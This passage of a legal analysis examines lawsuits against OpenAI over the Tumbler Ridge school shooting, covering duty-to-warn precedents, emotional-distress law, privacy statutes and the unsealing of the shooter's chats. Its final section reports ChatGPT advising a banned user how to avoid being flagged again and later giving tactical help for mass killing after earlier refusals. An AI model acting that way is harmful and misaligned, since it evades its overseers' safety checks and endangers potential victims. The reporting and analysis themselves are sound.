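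Several kinds of records could settle the matter. The file on the account may show who recommended what, who closed the case and when. A written referral policy from June 2025 might name the person who had to approve a report, and a few months of earlier referrals would show whether staff followed it. Emails and internal chats could show whether anyone asked global affairs for an opinion or a decision. The difference matters because companies often consult their public relations staff about sensitive matters without letting them decide. Messages from February 2026 are less useful, because Lehane's department would have been busy with the case once reporters were asking about it, whatever its role eight months earlier.

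The plaintiffs would also want to question the reviewers, Lehane, Kwon and Altman under oath. Courts sometimes protect top executives from questioning when lower-ranking employees can supply the same information. Altman would find that protection harder to get because he is a defendant and the plaintiffs say he personally approved the decision. OpenAI may try to withhold some messages as confidential legal advice, since its legal department was part of the process. Attorney-client privilege covers such advice, but it does not let a company hide facts such as who made a decision.

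If the records showed that one of Kwon's managers closed the case, with no evidence that Lehane's department was involved, the September allegation would be very weak. The main complaint, that OpenAI failed to call the police, would remain. The plaintiffs could still argue that the company's standard was unreasonable or that the manager misapplied it.

For now, Kwon's denial has no bearing on the dispute over whether the alleged facts are legally sufficient. The first amended complaints have replaced the September versions, so anything the plaintiffs left out is no longer part of the case unless they add it again. Press coverage does not make clear what they changed in the passage about Lehane. It matters whether that passage still says "on information and belief", because if the lawyers had obtained a document or a witness from inside OpenAI, they would have good reason to drop the phrase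 and plead the fact directly.

### When California law compensates emotional harm

The Guardian (2026) quotes Edelson describing "young kids who watched their teachers die, watched friends die" and expected to die themselves. Under California law, a person who was in danger may be able to recover damages for their fear, but to recover for witnessing someone else's death, a person usually has to be a close relative of the victim.

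Global News lists negligent infliction of emotional distress among the claims. California treats this as a form of negligence in which the harm is psychological, not as a separate wrong. Courts limit these claims because a single disaster can distress hundreds of witnesses, each of whom might otherwise sue.

The plaintiffs' best argument is that they were in danger. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), a case about people who drank well water containing toxic waste, the California Supreme Court said there is no general duty to avoid causing emotional distress. But a plaintiff can recover for distress if it results from the defendant's breach of some other legal duty and, with rare exceptions, only if the breach threatened physical injury. People in a school during a shooting should have little trouble showing a physical threat. Showing that OpenAI breached another legal duty is harder. If OpenAI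 had no obligation to protect people at the school by calling the police, this claim would fail along with ordinary negligence.

OpenAI could also cite *Lawson v. Management Activities*, a 1999 decision by a California appeal court. Employees at a car dealership saw a plane crash nearby and briefly feared it would hit them, and the court refused to let them sue over their distress. The thirty plaintiffs have a better case because they were inside the place under attack, shots came into some of their rooms, and the danger lasted much longer.

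A witness who was not in danger has to meet the rules for bystanders, which go back to *Dillon v. Legg* (1968). In that case, a mother saw a car kill her young daughter. California courts had previously rejected such claims from people who were not at risk themselves. The state's Supreme Court let her sue and told judges to consider how close the witness was to the accident, whether the witness saw it happen, and how closely the witness and victim were related.

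Judges applied these guidelines inconsistently, and in *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989) the same court turned them into firm requirements. A bystander must be closely related to the injured person, be present when the injury happens, be aware of it at the time, and suffer serious distress beyond what an unrelated witness would feel. The mother in *Thing* lost because she had not seen or heard the car hit her son, although she rushed to the scene and found him bleeding in the road. The court also said that, except in unusual circumstances, only parents, siblings, children, grandparents and relatives in the same household should count as closely related.

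A more recent ruling removes one problem for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, which is that nobody hiding in the school knew OpenAI had banned the shooter's account. In *Downey v. City of Riverside* (2024), a mother heard her daughter's car crash over the phone. The California Supreme Court held that she did not need to know at the time how the defendants had contributed to the crash. She only needed to be aware that it was injuring her daughter.

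Under these tests, Rushlow has a strong claim to have been in danger, since the shooter fired through her door. She would not qualify as a bystander to the killings in the library, because she was in another room and the victims were her pupils and her colleague, not her relatives. Yet much of her public statement is about losing them. OpenAI could argue that a jury should compensate her for the fear she felt under the desk but not for that grief. A psychologist or a jury would struggle to separate the two.

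The boy in the closet is in a similar position. According to his complaint, shots came into his classroom before he moved, and the shooter was on the other side of the closet wall for at least part of the attack. He also watched a girl die up close, but he could not recover as a bystander to her death because she was not his relative. The 13-year-old in the library, who survived in the room where most of the killing took place, may have the clearest claim to have been in danger.

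A teacher or principal in a distant part of the building would need more detailed evidence. A court might accept that a person with a gun threatened everyone inside, but it might also ask how close the shooter came, whether she could have reached the plaintiff's room, and what the plaintiff heard or knew at the time.

The separated siblings could each rely on the danger they faced themselves. Their fear for each other would probably not support a bystander claim, even though siblings are on the court's list, because the rule requires an injured victim and the sibling making the claim must have known of the injury as it happened. A brother who wrongly believes for an hour that his sister is dead may not meet the test, however much he suffers. The teacher who was with her nephew was in a position to see any injury to him, but an aunt is not normally a close enough relative unless the two live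 together, and the published accounts do not say that he was injured.

The aiding and abetting claim could avoid these limits. In civil law, deliberately making someone fear immediate violence is assault, even without physical contact. If the shooter assaulted the people in Rushlow's classroom and OpenAI knowingly gave her substantial help, those people could seek damages for that fear without relying on the rules for negligence. But proving that OpenAI knowingly helped is much harder than proving that it was careless.

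Whichever route they take, the plaintiffs will have to document their injuries. A negligence claim requires distress so serious that an ordinary, reasonable person could not cope with it. Rushlow writes that the career she loved now "terrifies" her, and medical records and therapists' testimony could support such a statement. Claiming serious psychological harm also gives OpenAI grounds to request those records and to have its own experts examine the plaintiffs, some of whom are children.

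### What the plaintiffs want

The plaintiffs seek compensatory and punitive damages. The complaints reported so far do not give a total, but in April Edelson told Global News that it was "hard to imagine that we won't ask for at least a billion dollars". By contrast, Rice's firm says the biggest punitive award in Canadian history is C$1.5 million, according to Tumbler RidgeLines.

American courts limit punitive awards too. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. A billion dollars in punitive damages would therefore normally require more than $100 million in compensation. Dozens of plaintiffs together could receive that much, but one teacher with psychological injuries is unlikely to.

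Rice wants the shooter's conversations and what he calls the "chain of command documents", which would cover the identification of the shooter as a threat, the recommendation to report her and the decision not to. The plaintiffs can get this material through discovery, before any trial, and Corley has already ordered the release of most of the conversations. The internal documents matter more for the allegation about Lehane, because the shooter's chats cannot show who at OpenAI read the recommendation.

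Finally, the plaintiffs want the court to order OpenAI to make safety reforms, issue warnings and report foreseeable, imminent violence to the police. Rice told Global News that preventing another attack is probably the families' most important aim. A judge, not a jury, would decide whether to grant the order. The plaintiffs would have to show that they themselves face a real risk of future harm from OpenAI's practices, which is difficult for people suing over a past attack by someone who is now dead. The judge would also have to define "foreseeable" and "imminent" clearly enough for OpenAI to know when it must call the police.

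CFJC Today reports that the plaintiffs want obligations for "major online platforms". An order in these cases would bind OpenAI and Altman but not rival chatbot companies, so legislators would have to make any rule for the whole industry. OpenAI could agree to stricter reporting rules in a settlement even if a judge would not impose them. That gives plaintiffs who care most about prevention a reason to negotiate, even though Edelson insists on a jury.

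## Whether OpenAI had a legal duty to warn the police

In California, as in most of the United States and Canada, people have no general duty to protect a stranger from someone else. If a customer in a bar overhears another customer planning a murder and does nothing, the victim's family cannot sue him for it. The rule can seem callous, but without it people could be sued over any danger they noticed and ignored. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs therefore have to show that OpenAI owed the victims a duty. Otherwise, they could prove everything they allege about June 2025 and still lose their negligence claims.

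The plaintiffs rely mainly on two exceptions. One covers a defendant who has a "special relationship" with the dangerous person or the potential victim. The other, negligent undertaking, covers a defendant who voluntarily takes on a protective task and does it badly. The plaintiffs also argue that ChatGPT itself made the shooter more dangerous. If it did, the ordinary duty not to cause harm applies and they need no exception.

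### Tarasoff and the special relationship

The best-known exception comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help have Poddar committed. Officers detained Poddar, decided he was rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then asked the police to return the letter Moore had sent them, and told staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes and to take no further steps to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

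This was her parents' account. A lower court had dismissed their suit before trial, so the judges had to decide whether the alleged facts, if true, would support a claim. Judge Corley has to decide the same question about the allegations against OpenAI.

The court ruled for the parents on the failure to warn. It held that when a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The court let the claim against Moore go forward even though he had called the police.

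The court based the duty on the relationship between therapist and patient. It held that the therapists' relationship with Poddar was enough, even though they had none with Tarasoff, and compared them to doctors who fail to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease.

The campus police officers won. They also knew about the danger and had questioned Poddar in person, but the court found that they had no special relationship with him or with Tarasoff and so had no duty to warn her. This part of the decision helps OpenAI because it means knowing about a threat does not by itself create a duty to act on it.

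The judges in *Tarasoff* left open whether a foreseeable danger could create a duty without a special relationship. The same court answered that question in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), a case about teenage athletes whose coach had sexually abused them. A plaintiff who blames a defendant for failing to protect her from someone else must first show a special relationship or some other recognised source of duty. If she does, a court weighs policy considerations such as the burden on the defendant, but it can use them only to narrow or remove the duty.

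### How California narrowed the therapist's duty

Four years after *Tarasoff*, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the court considered a county's release of a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and who killed one within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because he had not threatened an identifiable child. It also doubted that a general warning would have done much good. But it left room for liability when a threat is aimed at an identifiable group that someone could usefully warn.

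*Thompson* may be the most difficult precedent for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, since the county had custody of the killer, knew what he had threatened and still had no duty to tell the police. The plaintiffs can answer that the court was partly protecting the state's efforts to rehabilitate offenders, which a general warning would undermine, and that OpenAI has no such public responsibility.

California's legislature then passed a statute to limit therapists' liability under *Tarasoff*, according to *Psychotherapist's Duty to Protect Intended Victim From Patient's Threat*, part of the state's model jury instructions (CACI). Under *Section 43.92* of the California Civil Code (2022), nobody can sue a psychotherapist for failing to predict or prevent a patient's violence unless the patient has communicated "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim or victims".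 A therapist who receives such a threat can avoid liability by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. The limit is still in force (California Civil Code, *§ 43.92*, 2026).

So a Californian therapist who should have spotted the danger but didn't is now protected from a suit, although the court in *Tarasoff* would have held that therapist responsible. In *Ewing v. Northridge Hospital Medical Center* (2004), an appeal court described this as a general rule that therapists need not predict what a patient will do or warn anyone about the patient, except when there is an identifiable victim. In a related case that year, judges widened the exception slightly by holding that it also applies when the therapist hears of the threat from a member of the patient's family.

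### Whether OpenAI resembles the therapist

Sharma (2026) writes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has yet applied a *Tarasoff* duty to an AI company. (Sharma is a commentator on AI governance, not the province's attorney general of the same surname.) He found that British Columbia's complaint begins its legal argument with *Tarasoff* and repeats the headings of eight claims from *Stacey v. Altman*, a suit filed in April by the family of the murdered education assistant. The first of these claims is negligence for failing to warn the police.

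The plaintiffs' analogy depends more on what OpenAI's staff did than on what ChatGPT is. Unlike a phone company, which never hears the threatening calls it carries, OpenAI had software that flagged this account and trained staff who read the conversations and judged how dangerous the user was. If the plaintiffs are right, those staff found a credible threat to "real people", which is close to what Moore concluded about Poddar. In both cases, a superior then allegedly stopped the professional who wanted to act.

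The allegation that OpenAI's reviewers actually predicted violence also helps the plaintiffs with judges who distrust such predictions. In *Tarasoff*, Justice Stanley Mosk doubted that psychiatrists could predict violence reliably, and he refused to hold them liable for failing to predict it. He agreed with the result only because the therapists in that case had allegedly predicted the killing. Corley has to assume that OpenAI's reviewers also made such a prediction.

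The reviewers also had private information. Neighbours or teachers might notice a teenager's behaviour, but only OpenAI could read what she typed to ChatGPT. The Supreme Court of California wrote that a "crowded and computerized society" could hardly tolerate the added danger of a therapist concealing that a patient was lethal. The plaintiffs can argue that this concern applies to any professional who reads such conversations and keeps quiet.

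OpenAI can answer that the campus police had no duty despite their private knowledge, and that the plaintiffs still cannot point to a relationship like the one between a therapist and a patient. A therapist agrees to treat a particular person, meets them repeatedly and owes them professional care. OpenAI's reviewers never met or spoke to the shooter, who was one of hundreds of millions of users, and their job was to enforce the company's rules. People do use ChatGPT to talk about their problems, and its replies can resemble a counsellor's, but the plaintiffs would have to show why that gives the company a therapist's obligations to outsiders. OpenAI points out in its motion that ChatGPT told the shooter to seek professional help more than 500 times, which supports the argument that it was not offering professional help itself.

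The plaintiffs' better argument may come from *Brown*. An appeal court in that case had found that USA Taekwondo, the sport's national governing body, had a special relationship with the abusive coach because he had to register with it and it could bar him. That reasoning does not depend on a therapist's relationship with a patient, and OpenAI likewise registers its users and can ban them. But barring a coach takes away his access to young athletes, whereas banning someone from ChatGPT does not keep her out of a school, so OpenAI would say that its power over an account was not directly relevant to the harm.

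California courts can add to the state's list of special relationships. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court added the relationship between universities and their students, in a case where a student with known delusions had stabbed a classmate in a chemistry laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. Universities now have to protect students from foreseeable violence in class. But the judges stressed that special relationships have limits, and that a duty to a defined group is easier to justify than a duty to the public. OpenAI had no relationship with most of the people at the school. A duty based on its relationship with the shooter would protect anyone she might attack, and OpenAI could have similar duties for every other user.

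The same objection applies to the lack of an identified victim. Press accounts of the June 2025 review describe scenarios involving gun violence but do not mention a named target. A therapist who heard the same things might have had no duty under Section 43.92. The plaintiffs may have used the phrase "real people" to address this problem. It distinguishes a threat from fiction but does not identify anyone. If the conversations pointed to a particular school, the plaintiffs could call its pupils and staff an identifiable group. The date of any such reference would be crucial, because OpenAI could not have based its June 2025 decision on something the shooter wrote on her second account the following January.

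Section 43.92 does not apply to OpenAI, because the company is not a psychotherapist. OpenAI can argue that it would be absurd for a software company to owe more than a doctor who has treated a dangerous patient for a year. The plaintiffs can argue that lawmakers limited the duty for one profession because patients need to trust their therapists, and that OpenAI wants the benefit of the limit without the licence or the duty of confidentiality. OpenAI's argument seems to me the stronger one, though not by enough to make the outcome certain. Judges rarely like to impose a broader duty on a remote company than on the profession they borrowed it from.

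*Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019) is a federal precedent on websites. A mother sued the owner of a social network after her son bought contaminated heroin from someone he had met there and died. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court whose rulings bind Corley, found no duty of care because the site had merely provided neutral tools for its users to talk to each other. OpenAI's case differs in at least one important way, because the company's own product wrote half of each conversation and its staff then read what the user had written.

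### OpenAI's motion to dismiss on the merits

OpenAI's September motions concerned where the trials would be held. In a later motion, OpenAI challenges the claims themselves and rejects the idea that it has the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes this passage from TechCrunch's coverage. OpenAI could win on either of the two objections in this wording, that it is not a therapist and that a therapist's duty depends on an identifiable victim.

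OpenAI filed its motion to dismiss the suits between 22 September, when Sharma wrote that the company had not yet responded on the merits in any of the cases, and 19 November, when McIntyre reported that it was asking the judge to throw them out. Bot Mutiny dates the filing to Monday 7 December, but *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, says that OpenAI had filed weeks before and that a less redacted version became public that Monday. That version followed Corley's order of 3 December on the shooter's conversations.

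OpenAI had already argued against a duty to warn when Corley ruled against it on secrecy on 3 December. The argument was therefore not a reaction to that loss, as a filing date of 7 December would suggest.

Corley, not a jury, will decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn the police, because that is a question of law. If she finds no duty even assuming the plaintiffs' allegations are true, she could dismiss the failure-to-warn claims before the plaintiffs get to question anyone at OpenAI about the June decision. They might still get to do so if another claim survives and discovery continues.

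Corley also has to predict how California's highest court would rule, since federal judges follow state courts on questions of state law. She cannot ask the state court herself, but the Ninth Circuit could if the case reached it on appeal. A new question that affects so many companies would be a natural one to refer.

OpenAI is making a similar argument in Florida, where a woman has sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The first claim is harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because staff had read the shooter's conversations and thought them serious enough to ban her. OpenAI therefore has to rely more on the claim that it had no duty to warn, whatever it knew.

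### Negligent undertaking

The plaintiffs' other main argument does not require a special relationship. It relies on the rule that someone who chooses to help, without having a duty to, must use reasonable care. For example, a passer-by has no duty to rescue a drowning swimmer, but if he tells everyone on the beach that he will do it and then leaves, he may be liable if the others didn't help because they relied on him.

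California courts follow a rule from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law. The defendant must have undertaken to provide a service to someone, and must have had reason to see that the service was necessary to protect others. The defendant must then have performed it carelessly, causing physical harm. Even that is not enough unless at least one of the following is also true:

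- the carelessness increased the risk of harm,
- the defendant had taken over a duty that someone else owed to the victim, or
- the harm happened because somebody relied on the undertaking.

British Columbia alleges that OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting threats and referring them to the police, then did it carelessly. Sharma says the untested element of this claim is whether the authorities or the public relied on OpenAI to do that job.

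The dates of OpenAI's public statements are a problem for the plaintiffs. Its firmest public promise, "we notify law enforcement", comes from a post of 28 April 2026, more than two months after the attack, so nobody could have relied on it in February. Its autumn 2025 post came before the attack but after the June review, and said that staff "can" report, which is a weak basis for claiming that the company promised to do so.

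OpenAI's conduct may be better evidence of an undertaking than its publicity. By June 2025 it was using software to detect violent users and had a team that considered referrals, as Ann O'Leary's letter to Ottawa confirms. The plaintiffs can argue that a company takes on a protective task when it screens conversations for danger and decides whether to tell the police, whether or not it advertises doing so. OpenAI can reply that it undertook only to refer cases that met its own standard, which required credible and imminent planning. If this case did not meet that standard, the company did what it had undertaken to do.

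That reply will not work if the plaintiffs can show that staff applied the standard carelessly. It is stronger against the argument that the standard itself was too strict, because someone who volunteers to do something can usually decide how much of it to do.

Reliance is the larger problem. The RCMP, the school and the victims' parents did not know about the account. To have relied on OpenAI, any of them would have had to drop some precaution because they trusted the company to alert the police to dangerous users. Nobody has publicly described doing that. The plaintiffs might argue that people generally assume companies report dangerous users, but courts usually look for a more specific connection between a promise and what someone did because of it.

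The plaintiffs could instead argue that OpenAI increased the risk, but *Paz v. State of California* (2000) makes that difficult. A man hurt at a dangerous junction sued private companies that had been slow to install traffic lights there. The California Supreme Court rejected his claim because the delay had not made the junction more dangerous. OpenAI would likewise argue that failing to call the police did not increase the danger. The plaintiffs therefore need evidence that the company did increase it, for example that the ban taught the shooter to hide her intentions when she returned on a second account. Their allegation that OpenAI told banned users how to come back helps this argument more than the one about a special relationship.

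The thirty survivors who sued in September face an additional problem with this claim, because the rule refers to physical harm and most of their injuries are psychological. They would have to persuade Corley that the physical danger they faced in the school is enough.

Courts also have a reason to be cautious about this exception. If screening for threats creates a duty, a company that never screens is legally safer than one that screens and makes a mistake. The plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI screens accounts for its own reasons, including its reputation, and would be unlikely to stop. That may be true of OpenAI, but a small competitor with a tight budget might be more likely to stop.

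### What privacy law allowed OpenAI to do

Privacy law probably allowed OpenAI to call the police, though it did not require a call. OpenAI has nonetheless defended its cautious approach to referrals partly on privacy grounds.

The main American statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts when certain communications companies can disclose the contents of users' messages. An emergency exception allows a company to give messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The Act does not require the company to do so or penalise it if it doesn't.

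This exception may help explain why OpenAI's standard requires an imminent threat. A company that discloses a conversation when there is no emergency needs another legal basis, such as the user's consent, which companies try to obtain through their privacy policies. A lawyer advising OpenAI in 2025 could reasonably have suggested a standard close to the statute's wording. But the statutory test is whether the company sincerely believes there is an emergency, and a detailed plan is only one thing that could justify that belief.

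The Act's emergency exception is harder to apply in a Canadian case, because it covers disclosure to a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as an American federal, state or local body. On a strict reading, it does not let a company send a user's messages straight to the RCMP. OpenAI could have told the FBI and left it to alert the Canadians, as happened with the Brazilian farmer in 2026. The wording might therefore have delayed a warning, but it would not have prevented one.

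Whether the Act covers ChatGPT is also uncertain. Congress wrote it with email and data storage in mind, and a person chatting with software is not obviously sending a message to anybody. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI cited the Act when it tried to keep the shooter's conversations sealed, and that Corley found on 3 December that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If it does not apply, OpenAI had even more freedom to contact the police.

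Canadian law was similar. In June 2025, two provisions of PIPEDA, the federal privacy statute for businesses, allowed a company to disclose personal information but did not require it to. The first allowed disclosure without consent in an emergency that threatened someone's life, health or security, and the company then had to notify the person concerned in writing. The second allowed a company to report, on its own initiative, information that it reasonably believed to relate to a crime someone was about to commit.

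Canada's Supreme Court has made the same distinction between permission and duty. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a man accused of assaulting a sex worker had told an expert hired by his own lawyer that he planned to kill others. The court let the expert disclose this despite lawyer-client privilege, one of the strongest protections of secrecy in Canadian law. It considered whether an identifiable person or group faced a clear and imminent risk of serious harm, and it accepted sex workers in one part of Vancouver as an identifiable group. The ruling gives some support to the idea that the pupils of a particular school could be one too. But the court decided only that the expert could speak, and did not rule on whether victims could have sued him for keeping quiet.

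These laws weaken any claim by OpenAI that it had no choice, but they do not establish the duty that the plaintiffs need. A legislature that writes "may" has usually considered "must" and rejected it, so OpenAI can argue that Corley should not impose by ruling a duty that lawmakers in both countries left out.

### Proposals to make reporting compulsory

The plaintiffs would have a simpler case if a statute had required OpenAI to report the account. By the autumn of 2026, people in both countries were still asking for such a law. British Columbia's premier had urged Ottawa to write rules, and the University of Ottawa's technology law clinic had called the lack of rules a gap. When the province sued in September, its attorney general said she had written to federal ministers proposing changes to the Criminal Code "to ensure a pathway to human accountability for AI's actions". As described,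 the changes are broader than a reporting rule and might not include one, since making people answerable for what an AI system does is different from requiring them to report what a user tells it.

Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, told Bond in September that the United States had nothing close to a "meaningful regulatory regime" with independent authority over AI companies. He complained that only people who profit from the technology examine the companies' safety systems, and he favours requiring companies to report violent threats. He now helps run a nonprofit that studies AI risks, so he has a professional interest in the subject.

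The United States and Canada have both considered compulsory reporting for social media. In 2015 two US senators, Dianne Feinstein and Richard Burr, proposed making technology companies report terrorist activity they discovered on their services. A US bill first introduced in 2020 would have removed legal protections from platforms that failed to report suspicious posts about serious crimes. Neither proposal became law. In 2021 the Canadian government suggested requiring platforms to tell the police about content suggesting an imminent risk of serious harm. It left the idea out of its 2024 online harms bill, which died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

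Privacy researchers strongly opposed the Canadian plan. The Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies technology and human rights, objected that the plan would in effect deputise companies to police their users. A company that risks a penalty for failing to report, but none for reporting too much, will report a great deal. Most of the harm from false alarms falls on the users whom the police then visit.

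The objection is more serious for chatbots than for public posts. People tell ChatGPT things they would not put on a social network, partly because nobody seems to be listening. In his dissent in *Tarasoff*, Justice William Clark argued that a duty to warn would discourage dangerous patients from seeking treatment or speaking frankly, and so lead to more violence. A chatbot is not treatment, but a troubled user who fears being reported to the police may move to a service with no safety team, or to a model on a home computer, which no company can monitor.

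Another difficulty is that if the U.S. government ordered companies to search private conversations for threats, a court might treat the companies as agents of the state and apply the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. Prosecutors could then lose the evidence. The federal law on child sexual abuse material avoids this by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to look for it. Congress could write a similar rule for threats, but it would be harder to apply because a violent sentence may be fiction, anger or a plan, whereas an image of abuse is illegal in itself.

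Supporters of compulsory reporting can cite the majority opinion in *Tarasoff*. The therapists had warned that confidentiality would suffer and that predictions of violence were often wrong. The Supreme Court of California accepted that therapists make mistakes, but called the risk of unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for lives that might be saved. It also told therapists not to reveal threats routinely, and to disclose no more than the danger required. A reporting law could be similarly limited to cases in which a trained reviewer has concluded that the threat is credible.

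Some of the privacy objections are less persuasive because OpenAI already scans conversations, has staff read some of them and sends users' details to the police. A narrow law would leave that system in place but give the company less discretion over when to contact the police. Users would at least know the rule, and outsiders could check whether the company had followed it. But the law could still lead to excessive reporting, and it would give companies a reason to avoid recording that any threat was credible.

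The European Union's Digital Services Act contains a version of this rule. Companies that host users' content must promptly tell the authorities when they learn of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. The duty depends on what a company actually knows and does not require general monitoring. It is unclear whether a private exchange with a chatbot counts as hosted content, so the rule might not cover a case like this one.

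A new law in Washington or Ottawa would come too late for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, because it would normally apply only to future conduct. OpenAI can point to the unfinished debate and argue that legislators should decide a question involving the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. The plaintiffs can reply that California's judges created the therapist's duty in 1976 without waiting for legislators, who narrowed it nine years later.

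## The ChatGPT conversations and the fight to unseal them

For seven months after the attack, the public knew almost nothing about what the shooter and ChatGPT had written to each other. Her messages from before the ban are the best evidence of what OpenAI's reviewers could see in June 2025. The claims that the product helped her and was defective are based on ChatGPT's answers on both accounts. OpenAI asked to keep the conversations out of the public court file, and Judge Corley refused most of that request on 3 December 2026.

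### How the contents came out

The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the shooter had described gun violence over several days. The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI had contacted its investigators after the shootings, The Canadian Press (2026) reported on 20 February. Seven months later, reporters asked whether the force had seen the conversations. A spokesman did not answer directly, but said that investigators had used every legal means of getting information from digital platforms and that every company had complied so far (The Canadian Press, *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats*, 2026).

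Attorney General Niki Sharma said on 21 September that the provincial government had asked OpenAI for the chat history and the company had refused. "We should all be asking them why," she told reporters, according to Weichel. OpenAI had an ordinary reason to refuse, since the province had announced in July that it would sue, and companies seldom give evidence to a future opponent before they have to. The province therefore had to write its complaint without the conversations. It alleged that ChatGPT had a history of "continuing to mirror and validate users in crisis", a claim about the product in general rather than this user.

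Three days later the American magazine Mother Jones published extracts. Its national affairs editor, Mark Follman, told Vennavally-Rao that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history and spoken to several unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, had negotiated OpenAI's safety promises in February and March. After the report, his office said he "was not previously aware of the specific conversations".

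In November, Follman published a second report, again based on unnamed sources. By then the plaintiffs also had the logs. They quoted the logs under seal in their first amended complaints, and the province and the other public bodies attached a complete copy to theirs. The plaintiffs probably got the logs from OpenAI in confidence as part of the litigation, which would explain why the company had to justify keeping them secret.

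### What the two accounts contained

Follman reports that OpenAI closed the shooter's first account because she had asked for advice about mass-killing scenarios with a "famous real-world mall as the target". Earlier press accounts of the June 2025 review did not mention a target. The detail could help the plaintiffs because it identifies a place, and OpenAI argues that a duty to warn requires an identifiable victim. It would not settle the point, because the people who might be in a mall on some future day are not identifiable, and the shooter attacked a different place.

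The Canadian Press does not say who wrote the phrase about the mall. The phrase is good evidence if it comes from an OpenAI record or the shooter's own messages, but much weaker if ChatGPT wrote it later. The shooter told ChatGPT about the ban while using her second account, and it offered an explanation. It may have had no access to the review and may have guessed from what she told it.

In the same exchange, Follman reports, ChatGPT advised her on how to "never get flagged again" and told her, "You can still be twisted. Just be clever about it." Follman called the advice "quite astonishing". It gives some support to the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI told banned users how to return, though she had already returned and the advice was about avoiding detection on the new account.

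Follman says the accounts also contained discussions of weapons, long fantasies about mass killings and talk of becoming notorious. The shooter uploaded graphic images of violence against other people and of self-harm. ChatGPT sometimes refused her requests but later answered some of those it had refused, including by giving tactical advice about committing mass killings. Her last exchanges with the chatbot, on the day of the attack, were about when school shootings happen. According to CP24's description of the November report, ChatGPT praised something she had made for use with a weapon and later helped her improve it.

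In her order, Corley describes the shooter as someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues", and mentions an allegation that ChatGPT responded to requests for "violent sexualized fantasies". If the shooter told ChatGPT her age and described her condition, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nothing in the conversations distinguished her from an adult writing fiction.

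Follman read only part of the record, and a journalist will naturally choose the most alarming passages, but the extracts are probably genuine. OpenAI has publicly called the plaintiffs' quotations selective but has not said they were made up. Corley, who had the sealed filings, wrote that many of the communications were already public through media coverage, and she could hardly have written that if the published versions did not match.

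OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions, including whether its systems ever flagged the second account. The company has said it discovered that account only after the attack. Its software could still have flagged the account earlier without anyone reviewing the flag, or someone could have reviewed it without realizing who the user was.

### Two readings of the same conversations

The plaintiffs quote ChatGPT answers that they say validated a troubled teenager's violent ideas and gave her practical help. They also allege that updates to ChatGPT in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content.

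In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of selectively quoting and characterizing the conversations. It says ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, Bot Mutiny reports. It also says the autumn updates had the opposite effect of what the plaintiffs allege. After a run of cautious replies, the shooter wrote that she disliked the new version of ChatGPT, according to IT之家. She said she would use another AI tool, and OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent.

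Both readings could be accurate. A chatbot can refuse 1,800 requests and still give a dangerous answer to another, and OpenAI's reported defence does not necessarily deny that ChatGPT gave the answers the plaintiffs quote. The two sides disagree about which parts of the record matter. OpenAI's figures cannot settle that without several others, which the company does not appear to have released.

The most obvious missing figure is the total number of exchanges. ChatGPT refused nine out of ten of the shooter's messages if she sent 2,000, but fewer than one in twenty if she sent 40,000. Even the total would not be enough to judge the safeguards, because many of her messages may have been harmless. One would also need to know how many messages asked for something ChatGPT should have refused, and how many of those it answered.

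Counting refusals also gives OpenAI credit each time the shooter repeated a request and was refused again. If she asked for the same thing ten times and ChatGPT refused nine times before answering, the count would show a 90 percent success rate, although she got what she wanted. Follman's description suggests that this happened at least some of the time. A more useful measure would be whether she had an answer to each request by the end of the conversation.

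The replies that were not refusals could range from homework help to advice on killing people. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced what it calls safe completions, in which a model answers the acceptable part of a request and leaves out the dangerous part. Older models would have refused the whole request. According to Bot Mutiny, the cautious replies that preceded the shooter's complaint were safe completions. The total could change considerably depending on whether OpenAI counted such replies as refusals.

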